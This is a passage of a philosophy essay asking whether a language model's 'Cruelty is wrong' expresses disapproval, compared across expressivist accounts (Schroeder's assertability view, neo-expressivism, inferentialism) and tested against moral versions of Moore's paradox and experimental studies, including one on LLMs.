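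Hengst's account depends on how sincerity is defined. On Ridge's theory, Michael is sincere when he says "Cherries, yummy" in the mistaken belief that he likes cherries. A person could then say it sincerely without liking cherries, so by Hengst's definition the words would not express liking. Requiring only that speakers *believe* they are in the state would make the account circular, because Ridge explains sincerity in terms of the state that speakers take their words to express. Hengst needs Searle's simpler condition, on which Michael is insincere without knowing it.

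### Rules for assertion

Schroeder recommends that pure expressivists adopt what he calls assertability expressivism. On this view, every sentence has an assertability condition. The rules of the language permit people to assert the sentence only if they are in a certain state of mind, and the sentence expresses that state. English permits people to assert "Grass is green" only if they believe that grass is green, and "Cruelty is wrong" only if they disapprove of cruelty.

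This account resembles Gibbard's, except that speakers need not intend to convey that they meet the condition, and hearers need not learn that the speakers meet it. Schroeder describes assertability conditions as a device that theorists use to explain meaning. The creatures with the stick could not communicate through assertability conditions alone. People can talk about the world because some of the conditions involve beliefs, which are about the world.

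Schroeder's explanation of why the conditions always concern the speaker's mind draws partly on the debate about when it is proper to assert something. Philosophers disagree about whether people should assert only what they believe, what they justifiably believe or what they know. They usually assume that a sentence already has a content and then look for one general rule about asserting contents. Schroeder reverses the order, so that each sentence has its own rule and gets its content from the belief that the rule mentions.

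He also argues that breaking a rule of language should be a linguistic mistake, not a mistake about some other subject. The rules must therefore concern something speakers have special access to, which suggests their own minds. But this access is imperfect. When the minister's deputy, who wrongly believes that she disapproves of bribery, says "Bribery is wrong", she knows English perfectly but breaks Schroeder's rule because she is mistaken about her own attitude. Anyone who thinks such mistakes are common will find this argument for Schroeder's rules less persuasive.

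### A worked example

To see how the account works in detail, take three sentences:

- "Cruelty is wrong."
- "Cruelty is not wrong."
- "If cruelty is wrong, encouraging cruelty is wrong."

An expressivist has to assign a mental state to each of the sentences "Cruelty is wrong", "Cruelty is not wrong" and "If cruelty is wrong, then encouraging cruelty is wrong". To solve the part of the Frege–Geach problem that these sentences raise, the assignment must let "Cruelty is wrong" contribute the same thing to all three. It must also make the first sentence inconsistent with the second, and let the first and third together support the conclusion that encouraging cruelty is wrong.

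Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that disapproval is too simple to explain how negation works in moral sentences. "Not" can go in three places in "Jane thinks that cruelty is wrong". Jane may not think that cruelty is wrong, she may think that cruelty is not wrong, or she may think that *not* being cruel is wrong. "Jane disapproves of cruelty" has only two places for it. She may not disapprove of cruelty, or she may disapprove of not being cruel. Neither is the same as thinking that cruelty is not wrong, so disapproval alone doesn't explain that thought.

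In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder added the missing place for "not" by dividing disapproval into two parts. As Hengst sets out the proposal, there is a single positive attitude, being for something, and to think cruelty wrong is to be *for blaming* people for cruelty. Jane may then fail to be for blaming people for cruelty, be for *not* blaming them for it, or be for blaming them for *not* being cruel.

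Here FOR(…) means the attitude of being for something, *C* means blaming people for cruelty, and *E* means blaming them for encouraging cruelty. The assignment needs two general rules. First, if a sentence expresses FOR(α), its negation expresses FOR(not α). Second, if two sentences express FOR(α) and FOR(β), the conditional made from them expresses FOR(if α, then β). The three sentences then express the following attitudes.

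| Sentence | State it expresses | When English permits someone to assert it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is wrong | FOR(*C*) | Only if they are for blaming people for cruelty |
| Cruelty is not wrong | FOR(not *C*) | Only if they are for not blaming people for cruelty |
| If cruelty is wrong, encouraging cruelty is wrong | FOR(if *C*, then *E*) | Only if they are for blaming people for encouraging cruelty if they blame people for cruelty |

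The clause "cruelty is wrong" contributes *C* in every row, so it keeps its meaning inside the conditional. A person can be in the third state without being in the first, so she can assert the conditional without disapproving of cruelty.

The logic depends on Schroeder's stipulation that nobody can coherently be for things that exclude each other. A person who accepts the first two sentences is for blaming people for cruelty and for not blaming them for it. This conflict in her attitudes explains why the sentences are inconsistent. Suppose instead that someone accepts the first sentence and the third but says that encouraging cruelty is not wrong. She is in the states FOR(*C*), FOR(if *C*, then *E*) and FOR(not *E*). No course of action could satisfy all three, because blaming people for cruelty would require blaming them for encouraging it. That explains why the inference is valid.

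The assignment of states to sentences does not depend on who is speaking. We worked out the state that goes with the conditional from the states that go with its two clauses and the rule for "if", without needing to know whether a bishop, a bribed minister or a language model had produced it. The rules for asserting the sentences apply to any speaker. Speakers may differ in whether they meet the condition for asserting a sentence, but the condition is the same for all of them, so the sentence expresses the same state whoever produces it.

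The assignment of states to sentences has no place for the suggested requirement that speakers be capable of a state in order to express it, because it gives "Cruelty is wrong" the same state whether or not the speaker is capable of that state. A philosopher could add the requirement to a theory of what *speakers* express. The assignment may still depend on some members of the community having the capacity, since it is hard to see how a rule about disapproval could be in force where nobody had ever been able to disapprove of anything. But English speakers can disapprove of things, and one system without attitudes does not change that.

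"Cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval whether or not the model asserts it, because its assertability condition is the same in both cases. The model breaks a rule of English about assertion if it asserts the sentence without disapproving of cruelty, but not if it asserts nothing.

### What the assertability account costs

The example avoids sentences that mix moral and descriptive clauses. To treat "if" the same way everywhere, Schroeder's theory must also assign FOR states to descriptive sentences, so that "Grass is green" expresses being for *proceeding as if* grass is green. Hengst explains that this causes trouble because, by the rule for "not", "Grass is not green" would express being for not proceeding as if grass is green. That seems too weak, since someone with no opinion about grass might be for that too.

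Schroeder's remedy is that every sentence expresses a pair of FOR states. Hengst's simpler remedy adds a layer, so that "Cruelty is wrong" expresses being for being for blaming people for cruelty. The added layer is somewhat artificial, and Hengst ends up recommending dispositions to be in such states. None of these revisions involves the speaker, so the point about the machine does not depend on which of them is right. But they show how far a pure expressivist must depart from ordinary ideas about "Grass is green" to keep "Cruelty is wrong" connected to an attitude.

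Schroeder raises further doubts himself. Calling a sentence correct to assert may be making a normative claim. If expressivism applies to all normative claims, the theory's own central statements express attitudes, and he cannot decide whether this is an objection. Ridge may avoid the difficulty with a variant on which a sentence expresses a state if people who utter it become accountable for being in that state.

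Disagreement may also become a problem again. Sally can say that Jim's "Murder is not wrong" is false, but if Jim sincerely tolerates murder, she must admit that the rules of English permit him to assert it. Conversely, a user who hates cruelty can call the model's sentence true and still say that English did not permit the model to assert it. Neither combination seems absurd, as long as "permitted by English" does not mean "reasonable" or "right".

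Schroeder once thought that expressivists could avoid Sally's admission by permitting people to assert only what they *know*. Jim would then break the rule by asserting something false. But expressivists explain truth conditions through assertability conditions, and Schroeder later wondered whether their theory could be stated at all if a sentence had to be true before anyone could properly assert it.

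### Attitudes that only people express

Bar-On, Chrisman and Sias (2014), in *(How) Is Ethical Neo-Expressivism a Hybrid View?*, think that expressivists were wrong to put attitudes into the meanings of sentences. Their view, neo-expressivism, keeps Bar-On's distinction between people, who express states of mind, and sentences, which express propositions. On this view, a person who makes a moral claim expresses an attitude that can move her to act.

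One account assigns propositions to moral sentences for ordinary linguistic reasons. A good translation preserves the proposition, and the same proposition can occur inside a conditional or after "might". And if one person suspects that middle-class citizens have a duty to give to charity while another doubts it, there must be something that the first suspects and the second doubts. It can hardly be a belief, because neither person need believe that there is such a duty. None of this is taken to show that there are moral facts. The account states the proposition by repeating the sentence and leaves open, as a question for metaphysics, what, if anything, would make it true.

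On Bar-On's act-based account, an agent expresses a state of mind through some means. A person can express the same joy with a hug, a cry of "You're here!" or the sentence "I'm so glad to see you". If a model has no attitude, it cannot express one. Its sentence does not express one either, because no sentence does. The model's "Cruelty is wrong" then has its full ordinary meaning but expresses no disapproval.

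To explain what goes wrong when people make moral claims without the attitude, Bar-On and colleagues suggest that having it is a propriety condition on making such claims, as intending to keep a promise is a condition on promising properly. A psychopath who confesses that he acted wrongly but feels no guilt has made a moral claim improperly. They compare him with a chess player who moves a rook diagonally. An actor only pretends to make moral claims. A parrot that squawks "I promise" has not promised, even improperly, just as a one-year-old who happens to push a rook along a legal line isn't playing chess.

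These comparisons don't settle whether the model takes part in the practice of making moral claims, as the psychopath does, or doesn't, like the child. Its sentence means the same thing in either case. The model makes legal moves far more often than a child would, but the example shows that legal moves aren't enough to count as taking part.

The same authors imagine a community whose members use what look like moral words but never have the appropriate attitudes. They allow that its sentences may express the same propositions as ours. But if the community has entirely different propriety conditions, its members are not making moral claims. Similarly, people who uttered certain sentences with no thought of amusing anyone would not be telling jokes, even if we could translate every sentence.

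Neo-expressivism must explain how "wrong" is connected with disapproval if disapproval is not part of its meaning. Bar-On and colleagues answer that competent speakers know what a word is suited to express, just as they know that the insult "a-hole" is suited to expressing anger. As with "Yuck", this suitability looks like a fact about the word, and it holds when a machine produces the word. Expressivists could call it part of the word's meaning, while Bar-On and colleagues would call it a fact about use, so they partly disagree about what counts as meaning.

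Pure expressivists have a more serious complaint, because they wanted the attitude to explain what "Cruelty is wrong" means, and the act-based account explains it by the proposition instead.

### What one may infer from a moral sentence

Chrisman instead explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inference. Incurvati and Schlöder combine this idea with expressivism in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*. They explain a word's meaning by the attitudes people may infer from its use.

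They start with the attitude of assent. "Bachelor" lets people move from assent to one proposition to assent to another, as from "John is a bachelor" to "John is unmarried". "Wrong" lets them move to an attitude of a different kind. Two rules give its meaning, here with cruelty as the example:

- From disapproval of cruelty, infer assent to the proposition that cruelty is wrong.
- From assent to the proposition that cruelty is wrong, infer disapproval of cruelty.

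The rules for inferring one attitude from another determine which attitudes people are *committed* to having. Someone can have the first attitude without the second, because countless things follow from any proposition and nobody assents to them all. But if someone who assents to "Cruelty is wrong" is shown what follows, she must disapprove of cruelty or admit to a mistake.

Incurvati and Schlöder explain "not" with a further attitude, dissent. Someone who assents to "Grass is not green" is committed to dissenting from "Grass is green". Likewise, someone who assents to "Cruelty is not wrong" is committed to dissenting from the proposition that cruelty is wrong, and she could not give up that dissent without changing her mind. If she assented only to "Cruelty might not be wrong", new information alone could remove her dissent. The account therefore needs no special attitude of tolerance to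 explain "not wrong".

The theory does have to assume that assenting to a proposition clashes with dissenting from it, and critics may want an explanation of the clash. The authors reply that every theory has to take some conflict between attitudes as basic, and that Schroeder takes it as basic that being for incompatible things is incoherent. The reply seems fair, though it only shows that the two theories are equally well off on this point.

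For the inferentialist, the connection between "Cruelty is wrong" and disapproval consists in the inferences that the rules for "wrong" permit, which do not depend on what any particular speaker feels. If the model counts as assenting to the sentence, it is committed to an attitude that it does not have and perhaps could not have. If it does not, it has no such commitment, but the rules are the same. A user who reads the sentence and types "That's true" assents to it and commits herself to disapproving of cruelty, but the rules do not entitle her to conclude that the model disapproves of anything.

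They don't lead back to subjectivism either, because nobody can use them to derive "If I disapprove of cruelty, then cruelty is wrong." They connect disapproval with assent, and disapproval is an attitude, not a proposition, so it cannot be the "if" clause of a conditional.

The table shows each account's result for "Cruelty is wrong" when the sentence is produced without any attitude, assuming that the token is English and, where the account requires it, that expressivists are right to connect "wrong" with disapproval.

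| Account | What expressing a state amounts to | Main difficulty | Result for the attitude-free sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The state causes the utterance in the right way | Lies keep their ordinary content | It expresses no disapproval |
| Causal, with Hengst's amendment | The state causes normal, sincere utterances of the sentence | It is unclear which causes and which cases count | It expresses disapproval |
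| Conventional implicature | The sentence conveys by convention that the speaker is in the state | An implicature accompanies content and does not seem to explain it | The descriptive content stands on Boisvert's theory, though not on Ridge's, and the attitude it implies is missing |
| Indicatory | The speaker intends to indicate that he is in the state | It is puzzling why sentences need ordinary content as well | It expresses disapproval only if the model intends to indicate disapproval |
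| Indicatory, in the version Hengst takes from Davis | Speakers conventionally use the sentence to indicate the state | It needs an intention to indicate without an intention to inform | It expresses disapproval |
| Sincerity condition | The sentence's standard speech act is sincere only if the performer is in the state | It needs Searle's contested condition for sincerity | It expresses disapproval |
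| Assertability | The language permits people to assert the sentence only if they are in the state | It requires a controversial theory of descriptive sentences | It expresses disapproval, and anyone who asserts it without disapproval breaks a rule of English |
| Act-based | A creature with a mind shows the state by some means | Disapproval no longer explains what "wrong" means | It expresses the proposition that cruelty is wrong, and the model expresses no attitude |
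| Inferentialist | People may infer the state from assent to the sentence | It takes the clash between assent and dissent as basic | It commits anyone who assents to it to disapproval |

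## Testing the link with "Cruelty is wrong, but I do not disapprove of it"

Several of these accounts connect a model's "Cruelty is wrong" with disapproval only if English pairs the word "wrong" with that attitude. Expressivists say that it does. If they are right, competent speakers should find sentences like "Cruelty is wrong, but I do not disapprove of it" absurd, and we can check whether they do.

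In 1942, G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence could still be true, since people forget where they have been. A friend could say the same thing about the speaker without absurdity, and "If it is raining and I don't believe it, I'll get wet" is a sensible remark. The absurdity arises only when a person asserts both halves in his own voice. On the usual explanation, asserting the first half commits him to believing it, and he then denies that he does. Philosophers call sentences that could be true but are absurd to assert "Moore-paradoxical".

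Moore was replying to Stevenson, who had proposed the theory of emotive meaning. *Evaluative Discourse and Affective States of Mind* (Franzén 2020) quotes the passage, in which Moore compares moral claims to ordinary factual ones. He argues that a man who asserts that Brutus was right to stab Caesar implies that he approves, without asserting that he does, just as a man who asserts that he went to the pictures implies that he believes he went.

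The parity thesis is roughly that moral sentences express disapproval in the same way that other sentences express beliefs. If so, "Cruelty is wrong, but I do not disapprove of it" should sound as absurd as "It is raining, but I do not believe it." Subjectivists have to make the stronger prediction that the cruelty sentence is a contradiction. But people can easily suppose that cruelty is wrong and that they don't disapprove of it, so this prediction fails.

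### Woods's missing absurdity

*Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* (Woods, 2014) argues that the expressivists' prediction fails too. It starts with words that plainly express attitudes. "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox" sounds incoherent, and so does "Boo Yankees!" from someone who then denies any negative attitude to the Yankees. Bertrand Russell thought that ethical sentences express wishes, and "Would that everyone loved the beautiful, but I don't wish it" sounds just as bad. So the absurdity isn't limited to beliefs or to sentences that state facts.

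Woods hears nothing of the kind in "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it", or in "Murder is wrong, but I'm in favor of doing it". Nobody should let the speaker look after children, but it is clear what he is saying. "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" is different, because a listener can't tell what the speaker is up to. Woods concludes that these three claims cannot all be true:

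1. Moral assertions express attitudes such as disapproval in exactly the way that other assertions express beliefs.
2. When an assertion expresses a state of mind, adding a denial that one is in that state produces Moore's kind of absurdity.
3. Adding a denial of disapproval to a moral assertion doesn't produce it.

Woods gives up the first. Then either "wrong" is linked to disapproval by a different relation from the one that links assertion to belief, or English has no convention linking them and expressivists have misdescribed moral language. He favours the second conclusion. But a different relation would also be a problem for expressivists, who rely on the two relations being the same to explain why they aren't subjectivists. Schroeder's assertability account is vulnerable too, since a speaker who denies disapproving of cruelty is admitting that he is breaking the rule for asserting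 "Cruelty is wrong".

Still, someone who hears that murder is wrong expects the speaker to disapprove of murder. Woods explains this as a conversational implicature, which hearers infer from the speaker's choice to say what he did, and which the speaker can withdraw. "Some of the guests have arrived" suggests that others haven't, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have". People mostly call things wrong when they are criticizing someone or deciding what to do, so the inference to disapproval is usually safe. Woods argues that this isn't a conventional implicature like the contrast that "but" conveys, because a speaker can't comfortably use "but" and then deny any contrast.

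### Is "disapprove" the right word?

People who have no theory of assertion still balk at "It is raining, but I do not believe it." This weakens the common reply that ordinary speakers don't hear the absurdity in the cruelty sentence because they don't know that expressivism is true.

A better reply is that "disapprove" is only a label for the attitude. If, as many expressivists say, believing cruelty to be wrong is having that attitude, then the moral version of Moore's paradox is "Cruelty is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong", which everyone hears as paradoxical. The version with "disapprove" sounds better because speakers don't recognize the attitude under that name. Woods answers that expressivists such as Blackburn take moral talk to be a public practice of coordinating attitudes. People could hardly coordinate attitudes that they couldn't pick out with words as general as "against"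 or "in favour".

This is a fair demand to make of Blackburn. It has less force against an expressivist who claims only that a rule of English pairs the sentence with a state of mind, because people follow many rules of their language that they cannot state.

In everyday use, "disapprove" may also suggest censure of a person. Franzén imagines someone telling a friend that flying from Germany to Thailand every year is wrong, given the climate crisis. The speaker adds that he doesn't disapprove of the friend's doing it, because the friend enjoys the beach so much. Franzén offers this as further evidence against the standard expressivist prediction. But the speaker may only mean that he won't hold the flights against his friend, which he could say while still having whatever attitude "wrong" expresses.

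Franzén proposes that the right word is "find". English speakers say that Holmes finds a dish tasty or horrible, but not that he finds it vegetarian. "Holmes finds this cake heavy" is most naturally about how the cake strikes him when he eats it, not how much it weighs. Franzén argues that evaluative sentences express the states we attribute with "find", and that these states are non-cognitive. "Lying is wrong, but I don't find it wrong" sounds odd. However, the test sentence now contains "wrong" twice, as the version with "believe" does, and a cognitivist can say that finding something wrong is a way of believing that it is wrong. So the oddness supports expressivism only if these states are non-cognitive, and Franzén needs a separate argument for that.

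Toppinen (2014), in a reply also called *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, looks at the first half of the sentence instead. People often use "wrong" to describe the standards of their society, or standards they used to hold. When a speaker denies being against murder, the denial prompts hearers to take "Murder is wrong" in this descriptive way, and the sentence makes sense. The absurdity returns when the wording blocks that interpretation. Toppinen finds it incoherent to say "All things considered, we ought not to be cruel, but I am in no way against cruelty" (adapted from his example about murder).

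Woods anticipated something like this. "Delicious" has a descriptive use too, yet "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" is still jarring. Toppinen answers that the descriptive use of "delicious" is rarer and so comes to mind less easily. In *Expressivism Worth The Name*, Woods responds that hearers don't generally look for a charitable interpretation to make sense of incoherent remarks, and that even "Murder is wrong, it really is, but I actually ain't against it" sounds coherent to him. He also distinguishes two versions of parity. On the strong version, moral assertions express attitudes unless something marks the use as deviant. On the weak version, they express attitudes only some of the time, but in the same way that other assertions express beliefs.

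Toppinen can accept only the weak version, which makes expressivism an account of one use of "wrong" among several. That seems tolerable, as long as the uses are related. Toppinen and Venesmaa suggest that practical and descriptive uses might share one meaning, if expressivism explains how words get their meanings rather than what they mean.

### The experiments in *Ergo*

So far, the dispute rests on how certain sentences sound to a few philosophers. In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, published in *Ergo*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) report four preregistered studies that tested such sentences on native English speakers recruited online. Participants saw one sentence at a time and said whether it made sense, but they did not rate how odd it was.

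In the main studies, each participant judged 16 sentences. Half contained "think", as in "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong", and half contained "disapprove", as in "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it". Half were about the speaker and half about a named third person, such as Ann or Bill. The third-person sentences gave a baseline, since it isn't paradoxical to say that murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it. Participants might have rejected a sentence merely because the opinion in it shocked them, so the experimenters varied the act, using murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unexplained "what she did".

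A preliminary study tested whether Moore's paradox works as well with "wrong" as with a plain descriptive word, "common", and found no significant difference. Study 1 used the sentences above. Study 2 added "under any circumstance", in case people took "wrong" to mean "usually wrong". Study 3 added "that's my opinion", in case they took "wrong" to describe other people's standards.

| Study | Recruited | Analysed | First-person "disapprove" sentences |
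|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary ("wrong" and "common") | 80 | 49 | Not included |
| 1 (plain sentences) | 80 | 48 | Not significantly different from chance, about 54% accepted |
| 2 ("under any circumstance") | 100 | 53 | Significantly below chance, about 18% accepted |
| 3 ("that's my opinion") | 60 | 54 | Significantly below chance, about 15% accepted |

(The percentages are conversions of the regression estimates and apply to a typical participant, so they are not raw counts.)

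In all three main studies, people accepted first-person sentences significantly less often than third-person ones, and the gap was significantly smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". So denying one's own disapproval sounds worse than denying Bill's, but the effect is weaker than in Moore's original case.

Adding "that's my opinion" significantly widened the gap for "disapprove" sentences, as Toppinen would expect. Adding "under any circumstance" did not, even though acceptance of the first-person sentences was much lower than in Study 1. Presumably acceptance of the third-person sentences was lower too, perhaps because the phrase made all the sentences clumsy. The result for "that's my opinion" is ambiguous evidence for Toppinen, because a speaker who adds those words has *reported* an opinion against the act, and some of the clash may come from that report rather than from "wrong".

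There is also a reason to doubt the size of the difference between "disapprove" and "think". The experimenters excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person "think" sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones. This removed 32 of the 80 people in Study 1 and 47 of the 100 in Study 2. The rule was a check on attention, but it also selected people who showed a large gap for "think", without requiring one for "disapprove". Some of the difference could therefore come from the selection. (If most of those people were paying attention, Moore's paradox is also less universally obvious than philosophers assume.)

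A larger study has since come closer to agreeing with Woods. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, gives the abstract of a preregistered study in which Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner tested 1,200 participants. They varied the moral word, whether it was positive or negative, the person, and whether the sentence denied belief or disapproval. Moral sentences resembled Moore's in important ways, but participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. Willemsen and Baumgartner conclude that the parity thesis is false.

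Soria-Ruiz and Franzén are more cautious about their own results. They found evidence for parity if it requires only that the first-person sentences be worse than the third-person ones, but evidence against it if moral and Moorean sentences must behave exactly alike. The thesis is stated with the word "exactly", so the results count against an expressivist who means disapproval in the everyday sense. They do not refute one who uses "disapproval" as a label, because the experiments tested only one ordinary word for the attitude. Other everyday words may do no better, though. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think it fairly clear that a speaker can call murder wrong and add that he plans to commit it, which is a problem for Gibbard's view that the attitude is a state of planning.

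The results don't establish Woods's explanation either. Speakers can usually withdraw a conversational implicature without sounding odd, but participants in Study 1 accepted the withdrawal of disapproval in only about half of their responses. English speakers seem to associate "wrong" with the speaker's disapproval, but it remains open whether a rule of the language creates the association or hearers infer it from how people usually use the word.

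### Moore's paradox in language models

A language model could in principle handle the link between assertion and belief correctly without having beliefs. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, handle this link. All 200 test propositions describe the state of some object, such as "The side gate is closed," and the paper contains no moral sentences.

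For each proposition, the researchers wrote a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ending "but that's okay" and a contradictory one ending "but it isn't". They told the model that a person called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, then asked whether it made sense. They tested every model with and without intermediate reasoning. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, as people do. The exception was Haiku with reasoning switched on. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable, so the models weren't just matching a familiar string of words.

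The researchers then had the speaker read the sentence aloud instead of asserting it. A teacher asks each student to read a worksheet aloud and add a comment, and Robin reads "The side gate is closed" before adding "but I don't believe that". Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without it. Acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most models therefore distinguished words that Robin asserted from words she read out.

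It is less clear how they did so. In another test, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each one. They also asked which situations Robin might be in if she had said the Moorean sentence. If a model interprets Robin by working out what a speaker would say, its two sets of answers should match, but most models' answers didn't. In one situation, for example, Robin's evidence shows that a skywalk is safe, but fear makes her believe that it isn't. Most models rated her as likely to say that it wasn't safe, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when told that she had said the Moorean sentence, many of the same models rated this situation as likely.

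With reasoning on, models made this kind of error in 27% to 58% of the situations where it was possible, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning suggests that they used another method. When the prompt gave no context, the models cited a rule in 70% of their reasoning texts, either Moore's paradox by name or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence for that reason. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Zheng and colleagues treat it only as further behaviour.

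The study shows that a system can apply a rule connecting sentences with states of mind, and distinguish assertion from reading aloud, without consistently working out what a speaker in a given state of mind would say. It does not show how the models would treat "Cruelty is wrong, but I do not disapprove of it." It also gives no evidence about whether a model believes what it writes itself, because it concerns the models' judgements of Robin's sentences.

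### "As an AI I have no attitudes"

Suppose the chatbot answers the user who asked about the cat with "Cruelty is wrong, though as an AI I have no attitudes." This reply differs from the sentences in the experiments because it denies attitudes in general and gives a reason unrelated to cruelty. "Attitudes" here has to mean something like approval and disapproval. Philosophers usually count beliefs as attitudes too, but a disclaimer that also denied beliefs would undermine itself, since anyone who asserts "I have no beliefs" expresses a belief.

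The disclaimer might be a Moorean absurdity. On this reading, the first clause is an ordinary moral assertion that conventionally expresses disapproval in English, and the second clause denies the disapproval. The disclaimer would be absurd even though the denial is, by supposition, true, just as "It is raining, but I do not believe it" is no less absurd when the speaker really lacks the belief. This reading requires conventional expression, because the two clauses wouldn't clash without a rule linking "wrong" to disapproval. "Boo to cruelty! Though as an AI I have no attitudes" would be absurd in the same way, and it does sound worse than the disclaimer. Woods found the same contrast between "Boo Yankees!" and "Murder is wrong".

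Woods would say that the second clause cancels an implication. The user would normally infer that whoever calls cruelty wrong disapproves of it, and the second clause of the chatbot's reply blocks that inference, much as "in fact, all of them have" does for the guests. If the clause does nothing more, "Cruelty is wrong" keeps its full meaning in the reply, and disapproval was never part of that meaning. This conclusion is bad for expressivists, but it follows only if the cancellation doesn't make the reply sound odd. A guest who says "Thanks, not that I'm grateful" also stops his aunt from inferring that he is grateful, but his remark is peculiar because "thanks" still conventionally expresses gratitude.

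The remaining possibility is that the second clause signals that the first wasn't an ordinary assertion. Perhaps the chatbot is only describing the standards that people generally hold, as in Toppinen's descriptive use of "wrong". The first clause then expresses no disapproval on this occasion, and the chatbot could add without contradiction that people may be mistaken about cruelty. Or perhaps the sentence works like Robin's worksheet. The words "Cruelty is wrong" keep their usual meaning, including any conventional link with disapproval, but nobody is asserting them. On either reading, the disclaimer can sound natural even if a convention links "wrong" with disapproval, so its sounding natural is not evidence against one. But the user, who asked whether the boys' behaviour mattered, has then received only a remark about public opinion or a sentence that nobody asserts.

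*Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández 2026) reports six experiments, with 600 participants in all, in which people rated Moorean sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't think that" as better than contradictions and worse than ordinary conjunctions. In one experiment, it made no difference whether a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT had produced the sentence, which suggests that people don't excuse a Moorean sentence just because it comes from a chatbot. The sentences became more acceptable, though never as acceptable as ordinary ones, when the first half reflected someone else's perspective. In "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", for example, the speaker seems to be quoting the timetable. An explicit "as an AI" might shift the perspective in the same way.

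One could test this by comparing the moral disclaimer with a factual one, such as "The side gate is closed, though as an AI I have no beliefs." The factual disclaimer also undermines itself if its second clause is an assertion, but users may well read that clause as a product label. If they accept it as readily as the moral disclaimer, the mention of an AI probably explains both reactions, and the moral case is not evidence of anything special about "wrong". If they accept the moral disclaimer but balk at the factual one, that would support Woods.

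## Whether the conventions of English govern a model's sentences

Suppose English pairs the word "wrong" with disapproval. The pairing applies to a chatbot's "Cruelty is wrong" only if the line on the screen is an English sentence. A mark can have exactly the shape of an English sentence without being one, and philosophers disagree about what else it needs.

### Ants, a parrot, a sign and a loudspeaker

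*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts an example of Hilary Putnam's. Ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. The ants haven't said anything, although a passer-by can read the trail. If their trail had the shape of "Cruelty is wrong", it wouldn't express disapproval. The English sentence still might, because the trail isn't a token of that sentence.

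A particular shape isn't necessary either, since people also speak, misspell and mispronounce words. Shape also doesn't always determine which word a token belongs to. Stone and Stojnić point out that "racket" is two words. The one for tennis came through French from Arabic, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

A parrot's "Boo" has a history of the right sort, because the bird picked it up from people who were speaking English. Locke, in *Of Words*, denies that parrots are capable of language, however distinctly they pronounce words. That seems true, but the noise could still be an English word. A loudspeaker isn't capable of language either, yet a recorded "Smoking here is wrong" is still in English when it plays to an empty platform, and so is the sign about littering in the park.

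Some train stations assemble their announcements from separately recorded pieces, so passengers may hear a sentence that nobody has ever spoken. The sentence is still English, but somebody designed the system to join the pieces so that they inform people about trains. A language model also produces sentences that nobody has spoken, but nobody planned their content.

### Descent from human use

Luke has read one false sentence about Peano and knows nothing else about him. He can still refer to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it traces back to the man. On this externalist account of reference, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke developed the account for names, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies it to artificial systems.

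Mandelkern and Linzen use it to answer the objection that a model trained only on text receives nothing but shapes, and that shapes alone cannot determine what they refer to. They reply that the training text consists of forms "with particular histories of referential use". A model, like Luke, does not need to know those histories.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. In their example, Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, and they leave open whether a model belongs to such a community. As a reason to think it does, they mention that models take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!", most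 people would accept that he had joined their community. His case is good evidence that isolation from the world is no obstacle to joining, but weaker evidence about a system without a mind, since Izzy presumably wants to get out.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version that doesn't require membership. They distinguish basic meaning, which only a creature with beliefs, desires and intentions can give to an inscription, from derivative meaning, which an inscription inherits from earlier ones. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still refer to him. By this standard, the parrot's "Boo" is probably the English word too.

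New sentences are harder to explain, because there is no original to copy. Suppose a program picks single words at random from English text and happens to print "Cruelty is wrong". On their view, each word is English and has its meaning, but the whole isn't an English sentence, because the words were combined by accident. By contrast, a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name may print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the original sentence's structure.

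Preserving grammar isn't enough to make a model's new sentences meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model's sentences are meaningful because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. It produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

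This proposal classifies the cases plausibly. The ants' trail fails because it has no connection with English, and the random program's output fails because its words are in that order only by luck. A chatbot's "Cruelty is wrong" meets both conditions, and so does its remark that it would be wrong to unravel an aunt's scarf, even though that sentence may well be new.

### Does somebody have to mean it?

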